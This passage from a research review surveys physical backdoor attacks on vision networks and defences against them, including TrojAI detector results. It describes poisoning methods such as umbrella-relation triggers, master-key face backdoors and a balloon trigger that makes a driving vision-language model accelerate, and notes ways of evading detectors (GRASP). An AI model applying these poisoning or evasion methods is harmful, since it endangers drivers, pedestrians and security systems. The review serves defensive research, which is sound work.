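STRIP did better than chance. When set to reject 5% of clean pictures, it caught 41% of those with sunglasses but only 11% of those with the outline tattoo. The researchers explain that when two pictures are blended, bold digital patterns stay visible while real objects fade. Dark objects fade especially if the program adds the pixel values together. Black lenses add almost nothing, so the other person's eyes show through them, while a white square stays white because its pixels are already at the maximum.

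A detection rate of 41% may still deter an attacker who has to stand at a door. Three independent attempts in sunglasses would produce at least one alarm about 79% of the time, but real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because the same face and glasses appear each time.

Wenger and colleagues left out Fine-Pruning because it needs pictures that the victim knows are clean, which their scenario does not allow. STRIP also needs clean pictures, though only to blend with others. Fine-Pruning had completely removed a digital sunglasses backdoor, so including it could have shown whether it also works on real sunglasses.

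### A public contest with coloured polygons

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop backdoor detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, presents the results. The test teams trained 19,264 networks for many kinds of task, about half of them with a backdoor. Research teams submitted programs to identify which networks had backdoors, and NIST ran those programs on networks that the research teams had never seen. The tests concentrated on finished networks because many organisations get theirs from outside and can't inspect the training data.

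In the early image rounds, the testers pasted an artificial traffic sign onto a street scene and added a coloured polygon to the sign or the background. They edited these triggers into the image files rather than photographing them. Some networks had as many as four triggers. A trigger could also be conditional, working only on one class of sign, at one place in the picture or in one colour. To teach a network the condition, the testers also added polygons to pictures that did not meet it and left those labels correct.

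They also used colour filters as triggers. These filters, like those in the photo app Instagram, have no outline and can change the whole picture, for example by giving it a sepia tone. Reese and colleagues point out that such filters challenge the assumption behind many detectors that a trigger is a compact patch.

The main measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Many of the leading detectors used trigger inversion, which means working backwards from a network to its trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. In the five image-classification rounds, the best AUCs from inversion ranged from 0.86 to 0.93. Another team's inversion detector reached only 0.61 to 0.71 in the three rounds for which Reese and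 colleagues give its results.

Several teams improved on Neural Cleanse while still searching for small triggers. K-Arm, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, switches between labels instead of finishing the search for one before starting the next. It mostly returns to labels whose masks are small or shrinking fast, but sometimes picks a label at random so that it doesn't abandon the right one too early. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every label in full.

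TopoTrigger, from the research institute SRI, favours masks made of few separate pieces. This suits a polygon, and probably a pair of sunglasses, whose lenses are joined. It suits dot stickers less well, although Neural Cleanse found these objects most often in the face networks.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A network without a backdoor can still have patterns that change its answer, and a scanner may wrongly flag one as a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues describe this as a major source of false alarms throughout the programme. To leave fewer of these accidental patterns, the testers trained their networks to resist adversarial examples as far as they reasonably could. A customer who scans an ordinary network can't assume it was trained this way.

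Ex-Ray, also from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, tries to recognise these natural triggers. When a scanner finds a pattern that makes the network classify pictures of class $V$ as class $T$, Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the two classes, so that swapping their activations between a $V$ picture and a $T$ picture also swaps the network's answers. It then finds the neurons that distinguish plain $V$ pictures from $V$ pictures with the pattern. If the two sets largely overlap, the pattern works through an ordinary difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray dismisses it. Reese and colleagues report that this improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

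The same rule could let through a real trigger that looked like an ordinary feature. If an attacker's target is an employee who always wears glasses, for example, the program might classify a planted pair as a natural difference between her and her colleagues. The team did not test this.

### Searching the parameters instead

Weight analysis uses only the network's parameters, so it makes no assumptions about the trigger's shape. The detector computes statistics from the parameters of many networks known to be clean or backdoored, and a classifier learns from these statistics to tell the two kinds apart. Scanning a new network is then very fast.

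On the 2022 image-classification round, a simple linear classifier of this kind reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for trigger inversion. On an object-detection round from February 2023, the linear classifier reached only 0.52, which is close to guessing, while trigger inversion reached 0.93.

Weight analysis works best when all the networks began as copies of the same pre-trained one, because the detector can subtract the original and examine what changed. Networks trained from random starting parameters are harder to compare, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the order of the parameters but not the network's answers. Sorting the parameters in each layer by size helps remove these differences in order. On networks trained from scratch to classify CIFAR-10 pictures, sorting raised the AUC from 0.71 to 1.0. On a set of TrojAI networks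 with a similar design, it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, since sorting also discards where each parameter was.

A method from the University of California, San Diego, needs only the classifier's last layer. If a trigger works on pictures of every class, the classifier has to assign the target label to a much wider range of features than it does the other labels, so the weights leading to the target label tend to have an unusually large sum. The method adds up the weights for each label and applies a standard test for a single outlier.

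This is the same kind of comparison between labels as in Neural Cleanse, but it depends on the trigger working for everyone, not on the trigger's size. The sunglasses in Chen and colleagues' attack do work for everyone, but Reese and colleagues don't report a test on networks with a sunglasses backdoor.

They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the contest, especially as the networks grew larger, but it takes a lot of computing. Weight analysis takes little computing and works best on smaller networks when the defender has other networks to compare with. In large networks, a backdoor's changes to the weights are too slight to stand out.

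Reese and colleagues also say that trigger inversion assumes the trigger is consistent and small, in the network's features rather than in the picture. The methods can struggle when several triggers lead to the same label, or when the trigger looks like part of an ordinary picture, as a bandana or a pair of reading glasses would.

Removing a backdoor proved harder than detecting one, and Reese and colleagues regard complete removal without damage to the network as an unsolved problem. In a 2024 image round on removal, attacks still succeeded 24% of the time after simple pruning. Pruning also reduced the accuracy of networks that had never had a backdoor to 51%. A more successful method reduced the attack success rate to 7% by correcting the network's internal activations for each picture, without changing its parameters. It needed 300 clean reference pictures and a collection of other networks,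 half of them backdoored, to learn from.

### Triggers without an outline

Some later inversion methods no longer require the trigger to be a patch of pixels. FeatureRE, from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, searches among the network's internal features. Let $h$ be the features of a picture at some layer. The team observed that pictures with a trigger tend to satisfy a condition of the form

$$m \odot h = m \odot p,$$

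where $m$ now selects certain features instead of certain pixels, and $p$ gives the values they take. The other features can vary freely. A sepia filter changes every pixel by a different amount, so it has no small mask in the picture, but it may still push the same few features to the same values each time. FeatureRE looks for such a condition while also limiting how much the picture itself changes. It detected backdoors with 93% accuracy in tests on standard image collections, and the repairs based on it reduced the attack success rate to 0.26%.

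UNICORN generalises the idea. Its starting point is that every trigger replaces something, though not always pixels. An invertible function $\phi$ translates the picture into another form, such as a list of the frequencies it contains, and the trigger replaces part of that:

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1 - m) \odot \phi(x) + m \odot p\big).$$

If $\phi$ changes nothing, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. UNICORN searches for the translation as well as the mask and pattern. Across eight kinds of attack, its reconstructed triggers produced the target label 95.6% of the time on average.

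Reese and colleagues describe no tests of either method on photographs of real objects. Sunglasses vary in angle and brightness between photographs, but a network that recognises them reliably must represent them in a fairly stable way. Searching the network's features is therefore more promising than searching for a fixed patch, although ordinary glasses may produce similar features without being a trigger.

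Attackers have adapted to inversion too. The search works partly because a backdoored network also responds to near copies of its trigger, so the program can move from these to the real one step by step. A team at Indiana University developed GRASP, a way of training the backdoor that changes how the network responds to near copies, so that this kind of search no longer finds the trigger.

This may be less useful for a physical trigger, which has to work even though no two photographs of it are alike. In the same team's mathematical model, detectability depends on how far the backdoored task differs from the ordinary one, and the limits on that difference rise with the share of inputs on which the trigger works. A trigger that tolerates small changes works on more inputs. An attacker who makes the glasses work reliably in front of a camera may therefore make the backdoor easier to detect,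 if the detector can search for glasses.

### Searching for things a person could wear

Raj, Pal and Arora designed their search for accessories, which they presented at a conference in 2021 and posted online in 2025, to detect backdoors in face-recognition networks. Instead of free patterns of pixels, it tries objects that an attacker could wear at a door. If $k$ is the accessory, $u$ its position and $s$ its size, the aim for each label $t$ is to find

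$$\max_{k,\,u,\,s} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_x \mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(T_{k,u,s}(x)) = t\big],$$

the largest share of faces that any accessory turns into the target. Here $T_{k,u,s}(x)$ is the face with the accessory on it, and the bracket counts 1 when the network names the target and 0 otherwise.

The accessory search has far fewer possibilities to cover than Neural Cleanse. For a colour picture of 47 by 55 pixels, the input size of DeepID, Neural Cleanse optimises 2,585 mask values and 7,755 colour values. The accessory search selects one item from a list and a few numbers for its position and size. It doesn't favour small objects, so a trigger as large as a pair of sunglasses isn't missed because of its size, and it can't return a scatter of pixels that nobody could wear.

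The researchers wanted to identify the trigger object as well as detect the backdoor, because a guard who knows that the trigger is a red hat, for example, can watch for one. The method's five best guesses included the correct description in 74% of cases, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. If both figures refer to the 50 backdoored networks that Raj and colleagues trained, the difference is nine networks (37 against 28).

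Brute-force search worked fairly well because the list of accessories was short. The larger problem is that a successful search doesn't prove that a network has a backdoor, since the program also found an accessory that fooled half of the clean networks. A company that relied on this result alone would reject many clean networks, though it might reasonably want to know that a hat can fool them.

The search can also find only the kinds of object on its list. Wenger and colleagues' tattoos, dot stickers and strip of tape would each need a separate entry, and the smile that Sarkar and colleagues used is not an accessory. Adding entries makes the search slower and more likely to find an object that causes errors in a network with no backdoor.

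## Triggers against complete vision systems

Most of the networks described so far received a picture of one object and chose its label from a fixed list. Cars and security cameras usually capture scenes with many objects, and an object detector has to find each one before labeling it. The sign detector in *BadNets* already did both, but Gu and colleagues attacked only the labeling.

### Four ways to corrupt a detector

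Each training picture for a detector has a list of entries $(b_i, c_i)$, where $b_i$ gives the four coordinates of a box around an object and $c_i$ is the object's class. The detector learns to produce a similar list with a confidence for each entry. An attacker who can edit the training list can therefore change the boxes as well as the classes. *BadDet* (Chan et al., 2022) defined four attack goals and tested them on two common detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3.

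| Goal | Change to the training list | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Regional misclassification | The object with the trigger gets the target class | The detector finds that object but misnames it |
| Global misclassification | Every object in the picture gets the target class | One trigger changes the names of all the objects |
| Disappearance | The object's entry is missing | The detector does not report the object |
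| Generation | An extra entry marks a place where there is no object | The detector reports an object that isn't there |

Researchers still use these categories. *ODPure* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from detectors, sorts attacks into misclassification, disappearance and generation.

Measuring success is harder than with a classifier, because a box can have the right name and be in the wrong place. The usual test is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

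$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}.$$

If the true box is 40 by 40 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels to the right, they share 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 0.6. Many studies count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

Making a detector miss an object is usually harder than making it misclassify one. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each object and then discards the duplicates through non-maximum suppression. A misclassification attack needs only one confident box with the target class, while a disappearance attack must suppress every box that would have detected the object. If there were 20 such boxes and the trigger suppressed each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the object would disappear only 36% of the time. In practice the boxes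 are far from independent, so the true figure should be higher.

### Stickers filmed from a moving car

Wenger and colleagues had found that networks trained on faces with pasted sunglasses or bandanas responded to the real objects about as often as to pasted ones. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion about road signs and vehicles. In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, they write that the usual method of pasting triggers into the training data works on classifiers but does not lead to effective attacks on detectors in the real world.

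Doan and colleagues tested triggers in conditions much closer to actual use than a single photograph of a sticky note. They mounted a Samsung Galaxy phone on a dashboard and filmed signs from 10 to 60 metres away while driving past at 30 to 80 km/h. The triggers were a Post-it note and a flower sticker. The note was at the top of the sign in some videos, and at the bottom or next to the sign in others. For a second task, a drone filmed moving cars from 20 metres above, with one of two other stickers on top of each car. The 44 videos contain more than 32,000 frames, shot in direct sun and in shade, and some of the videos have no trigger.

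The trigger's size in the image is one likely reason for the disagreement with the face study. Suppose the phone's lens covered about 70 degrees, which is typical for a main camera. In a frame 3,840 pixels wide, a 7.6 cm note would then be about 21 pixels wide at 10 metres and 3.5 pixels wide at 60 metres. Detectors often shrink the frame first. If the frame were shrunk to 1,280 pixels wide, the note would be about 7 pixels wide at 10 metres and barely more than one at 60 metres. Sunglasses in a close-cropped face image 224 pixels wide span well over 100 pixels.

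*DETOUR* shows how much trigger size can matter. It trained a detector with a pasted trigger that was always 50 pixels wide and in the same corner. The attack success rate was 87% at that width, about 70% at 100 pixels, and below 10% at 10 pixels. The drop on road signs should be less steep, because stickers pasted in proportion to the signs would have varied in size during training.

The faces were also mostly well lit and seen from the front, while the dashboard camera passed each sign at a changing angle and in uncontrolled light. *Detector Collapse* (2024) describes a smaller test of this kind, with 100 consecutive frames in each range of angles and distances, covering 15 to 165 degrees and 1 to 5 metres. Triggers with a fixed pattern became much less reliable as angle and distance changed.

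A third difference is that the face study tested its networks on people from the training set, whereas a sign detector has to recognise the trigger on a sign it wasn't trained on, somewhere in a cluttered scene. The detector's training also teaches it to ignore small patches of colour in the background. Because the two studies differ in all these respects at once, comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

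Doan and colleagues developed a method called MORPHING to overcome the problem. According to *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), the program divides a training scene into a grid and inserts objects into the empty cells, using pictures of physical triggers from a specially prepared collection. The attacker therefore needs such a collection and scenes with enough empty space. In some of Doan and colleagues' demonstration videos, detectors misclassified give-way and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. In others, they failed to detect stop signs and several other kinds of sign.

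### The same signs, tested again

Dunnett and colleagues used the MORPHING study's pictures of real signs to compare several attacks. They trained four detectors on Mapillary's public collection of traffic signs, with a blue square pasted onto some of the signs, then tested them on real signs with a real blue sticker. The misclassification columns below show the results for Chan and colleagues' method. The disappearance columns show the results for a simple variant in which the attacker removes the boxes of objects with the trigger, whatever their class. All figures are averages over three sticker placements.

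| Detector | Target class reported: pasted | Target class reported: real | True class also reported: real | Sign missed: pasted | Sign missed: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93% | 80% | 81% | 59% | 15% |
| Faster R-CNN | 96% | 94% | 99% | 4% | 0.5% |
| DINO | 94% | 80% | 22% | 94% | 70% |
| YOLOv5 | 97% | 82% | 22% | 65% | 36% |

For misclassification, these figures contradict the claim that pasted triggers don't carry over to real stickers. The attack succeeded with real stickers 80% to 94% of the time, at most about 15 points below the rate with pasted ones. MORPHING itself did worse in this comparison, with 42% to 77% on real signs. But Dunnett and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they sorted the signs into broad groups, which may be easier to attack than a single speed limit.

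The fourth column matters because a detector can report two classes for the same sign, and the usual success rate counts only the target class. With Faster R-CNN, the target class appeared on 94% of the real signs and the true class on 99%, so the detector must have reported both on at least 93% of them. A car's response would then depend on how its other software chooses between the two. An attack that makes the detector report "speed limit" as well as "stop" is less dangerous than one that makes it report "speed limit" instead.

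Disappearance attacks carried over to photographed stickers much less well than misclassification attacks, though the camera does not explain every failure. On Faster R-CNN, the attack also failed with pasted stickers, so the training had never planted a working backdoor. On FCOS, the success rate fell from 59% with pasted stickers to 15% with photographed ones, which fits Doan and colleagues' argument. Their general conclusion therefore seems too strong for misclassification and about right for disappearance, at least with small stickers.

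Dunnett and colleagues blame the duplicate detections on the training method. Deleting or renaming an entry in the training list only indirectly teaches the detector not to give the true class. *BadDet+* adds a penalty that does so directly:

$$P = \sum -\log\big[1 - \sigma(z - \tau)\big], \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

The sum covers all predicted boxes that overlap strongly with an object carrying the trigger. The score $z$ measures how strongly the detector favours the object's true class, and $\tau$ is a limit set by the attacker. The penalty is 0.007 when $z$ is 5 below the limit, 0.69 at the limit, and 5.0 when $z$ is 5 above it. Training thus lowers the score for the true class, and the ordinary loss teaches the detector to predict the target class or no object instead.

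With the penalty, Faster R-CNN still reported the true class on 27% of real signs, down from 99%, and FCOS did so on 44%, down from 81%. The disappearance attack now succeeded on 60% to 85% of real signs across the four detectors. On YOLOv5, however, the success rate of misclassification fell from 82% to 68%, and Dunnett and colleagues acknowledge that the older method may still be preferable in some cases.

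This improvement requires control over the training process, which Chen and colleagues' insider doesn't have. Dunnett and colleagues also increased the share of poisoned data in the older attacks, even to 100%, but didn't get consistent results. They concluded that poisoning the data alone is unreliable against detectors.

### Shirts, hats and basketballs

The highest reported success rates on real people came from triggers larger than a sticky note. In *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), Ma, Li and colleagues made people wearing a particular T-shirt disappear from a detector's output. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) extended this to hats and other scenes, with about 11,800 annotated images and video frames. The box around a person vanishes when that person is near the trigger object. The attack succeeded nearly every time in most of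 the 19 test videos. Faster R-CNN was more resistant when the attacker could only poison the data, which agrees with the results on road signs.

The T-shirt studies tested their attacks in real scenes. According to *CIS-BA*, they also used many real photographs to poison the training data and added more from situations in which the attack had worked badly. They therefore don't settle whether pasted triggers carry over to real scenes. They do show that detectors can learn to overlook a person when a familiar garment is present, provided the attacker takes the necessary photographs. A shop-bought shirt has the same drawback as jeans and chairs as triggers, since the detector would also overlook anyone else wearing the same shirt.

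*Detector Collapse* trained the detector on the varied features of a basketball rather than one fixed pattern, then placed a real ball in front of the camera. The attack's success rate stayed high as the angle and distance changed. A ball looks much the same from every side, so a change of angle alters its appearance less than that of a flat sticker. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) kept the artificial trigger but scaled it with the object. It trained the detector on pictures with added noise, which a program had chosen to make the trigger as hard as possible to detect. The researchers report that this worked in digital, virtual and real tests.

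### A person under an umbrella

*CIS-BA* does without a special object altogether. The trigger is a relation between two ordinary objects, such as a person standing under an umbrella. Let the person's box run from $x_1$ to $x_2$ horizontally and have its top edge at $y_1$, and let the umbrella's box run from $X_1$ to $X_2$ and from $Y_1$ to $Y_2$. The trigger is present if

$$X_1 < x_1 < x_2 < X_2 \quad \text{and} \quad Y_1 < y_1 < Y_2.$$

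If the umbrella covers pixels 100 to 220 horizontally, a person whose bounding box runs from 130 to 190 and whose head is level with the umbrella meets the condition. If the person steps sideways so that the box runs from 170 to 230, the trigger is no longer present.

The attacker only has to edit labels, so a dishonest labelling firm could carry out the attack. A program searched the 118,287 training pictures of COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and found 1,779 that met the condition. It then relabelled the people under the umbrellas as "stop sign" or deleted their boxes. The attack became reliable once at least 0.9% of the pictures, about 1,065, were poisoned.

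The researchers tested the attack on nine videos filmed with an iPhone 13. In six of them, the person stayed steadily under the umbrella. Lighting ranged from indoor light to strong sun. The person turned through a full circle in one video and moved between 1 and 17 metres from the camera in another. For two versions of YOLO, average success rates were 98.8% to 99.7% in the six videos with the person steadily under the umbrella, and 95% to 98% when the umbrella's position kept changing.

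The people, umbrellas and camera were all new to the detector, so this tests transfer better than using training and test pictures from the same session. The videos also include frames that show a person and an umbrella outside the trigger position. The attack took effect by mistake in 0.5% to 3.9% of these frames on average, so ordinary errors can't explain the high success rates. In one video the rate reached 11%, mostly because the umbrella was close to the limit.

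The 17,100 frames are less evidence than they seem, because successive frames are nearly identical. At 60 frames per second, they amount to less than five minutes of film, with two people and two umbrellas.

*CIS-BA* and the road-sign experiments seem to disagree about whether poisoned data is enough. The triggers may explain the difference, because an umbrella is about as wide as the person under it, while a sticker covers a small part of a sign. *CIS-BA* found some evidence for this inside one detector. The part that divides the picture into a 40-by-40 grid reacted to the trigger, while the part with an 80-by-80 grid did not, probably because its cells cover too small an area to include both the person and the umbrella.

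A trigger this common is hard for the attacker to keep secret. COCO's validation set has 5,000 pictures, and if people under umbrellas are as common in it as in the training set, the backdoor would take effect in about 75 of them. The average accuracy hardly changes, but a customer who looked through the mistakes would find many people with umbrellas labeled as stop signs. Once the system was in use, the first rainy day would expose the backdoor. *Phantom*, presented at CVPR in 2026, also uses interactions between objects as triggers. It interferes with non-maximum suppression and reports success in physical settings.

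### The mug

*DETOUR* aims for a trigger that works anywhere in the scene, because an attacker often can't control where an object will appear in the frame. It pastes photographs of a mug into COCO pictures, moves the mug across each test picture in steps of 50 pixels, and averages the success rate over all positions.

With a mug 50 pixels wide, the attack's average success rate across six goals was 91%. A *BadNets*-style attack, trained with the trigger always in the top left corner, succeeded 21% of the time. Both attacks succeeded about 94% of the time when the trigger was in that corner.

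The researchers edited the test pictures in the same way as the training pictures, so every mug had the sharp edges and lighting of the original photographs. The tests therefore don't show that the attack works with a real mug on a table. *DETOUR* addresses the changes in position, size and angle that a camera causes, but not those in light, focus and surroundings. The attacker also controls the whole training process and poisons 30% of the pictures for misclassification and 70% for disappearance, which is too many for an insider to add to a dataset unnoticed.

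### Defences that expect one answer

Many defences for classifiers assume that a picture has one label. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that this doesn't hold for object detectors. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a pattern that moves every picture to one class, but a disappearance attack has no target class, and a trigger may affect only one object out of twenty. ODSCAN adapts the search to detectors but, according to the same paper, fails when the attack doesn't turn one particular class into another.

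Chan and colleagues proposed Detector Cleanse, which works much like STRIP. It blends pieces of clean objects into each box and checks whether the detector's uncertainty is unusually low, as after a misclassification, or unusually high, as after a disappearance. On 30 pictures with the umbrella trigger, it caught misclassifications in five (16.7%) and disappearances in one (3.3%). *CIS-BA* suggests that the added pieces disturb the relation between person and umbrella, so the backdoor no longer behaves as the defence expects. The paper also claims that its attack evades DJANGO, a search for small triggers, but supports this with an argument and gives no detection rate.

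Further training on clean pictures did not reliably help either. Chan and colleagues found that their backdoors survived it. Dunnett and colleagues retrained detectors on 50 or 100 clean pictures, and the disappearance attack in *BadDet+* still succeeded more than 40% of the time in most cases. Retraining on so few pictures is a weak version of the defence.

### Faces without a list of names

Chen and colleagues' network chose among 1,283 names, all of them in its training set. A company that used such a system would have to retrain it for every new employee. Most face-recognition systems in use work differently. One program finds the face in the camera picture and marks points such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. A second step rotates and scales the face so that these points are always in about the same place. A network then turns the aligned face into a list of numbers, its feature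 vector $h(x)$, and the system compares this with the vector $h(e)$ of a photograph $e$ taken when the person enrolled. It accepts the match if

$$\frac{h(x) \cdot h(e)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert \, \lVert h(e) \rVert} \;\ge\; \tau,$$

that is, if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The left side is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. A new employee needs only one photograph and no retraining.

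Alignment helps the attacker by moving the glasses to nearly the same position in every picture, which removes much of the variation that makes static triggers fail. But dark lenses hide the eyes, which may make alignment less accurate, and the attack fails if the face detector misses the wearer. Wenger and colleagues' bandana trigger still worked on automatically cropped faces, but their network also chose from a fixed list of names.

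The larger change is that the training data no longer has a label for the attacker's target. The firm that trains the network uses public photographs of strangers, which don't include the employee whom the attacker wants to impersonate. Yao and colleagues' attack works without that label by linking the trigger to a particular person's features, but the attacker must know in advance who that person will be.

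A simple poisoning attack might still help an attacker. If the attacker put many faces with the same glasses under one name in the training set, the network would learn to give them all similar feature vectors, and it would continue to do so after the names were discarded. If an accomplice enrolled in those glasses, the system might then mistake anyone else who wore them for the accomplice. Dark sunglasses probably wouldn't be allowed in an enrolment photograph, but reading glasses might be.

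Guo, Tondi and Barni described a more general solution in 2021, which they call a master-key backdoor. Their network checks whether two face images show the same person. The attacker trains it to report a match whenever one of the images shows his own face, so he can pass as anyone, including people who enrol years later. Because his face is the trigger, he doesn't need to wear anything that a guard could ask him to remove. The attack suits a passport gate, which compares a traveller with one photograph. In a system that searches a whole staff list, he would match everybody, which could look suspicious.

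In 2025, Le Roux and colleagues examined whole pipelines, planting backdoors in face detectors as well as in the networks that compute the features. One attack made the detector find a face where there was none, and another shifted the points used for alignment, so that the next network received a distorted face. They found that one backdoored part can be enough to defeat the whole system, so a company that checks only the recognition network would miss some of these attacks. To make a sunglasses trigger work on every employee, somebody still has to tamper with a component. This would most likely happen at the supplier, as in *BadNets*, because the insider in Chen and colleagues' scenario no longer has a training set to poison.

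### Models that drive and robots that grasp

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes an attack on programs that detect the edges of the lane rather than classify objects. The researchers put a trigger object into up to 100 training pictures and redrew the lanes in them. In one example, the trigger then made four lane-detection programs rotate the lane they detected by 31 to 39 degrees, enough to send a car that followed it off the road.

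In some newer driving systems, a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text, decides what the car should do. Ni and colleagues, in *Physical Backdoor Attack Can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, used everyday objects to trigger backdoors in such models. They tested two models, five trigger objects and two kinds of dangerous behaviour, and produced the training pictures automatically from written instructions. When a pedestrian was holding a red balloon, the backdoored model chose sudden acceleration 92% of the time. This rate describes only the model's decisions, and a car may also have an emergency brake that works independently of the model.

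*FIGhost* covers vision-language models as well as detectors. It tests fluorescent ink under real conditions, with the trigger in front of a camera, but a misread sign does not necessarily lead to a driving error.

Work on robots has the same gap between simulation and hardware. In *TrojanRobot* (2024), Wang, Pan and colleagues inserted a backdoored vision-language model into a robot arm's software and tested the attack on a real arm, a UR3e. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (2025) studies models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. Its triggers are objects in the robot's surroundings, but the tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. A simulator draws the trigger the same way in training and testing, as an editing program does when it pastes a sticker onto a sign, so a high success rate in simulation does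 not show whether a real object under real lighting would have the same effect.
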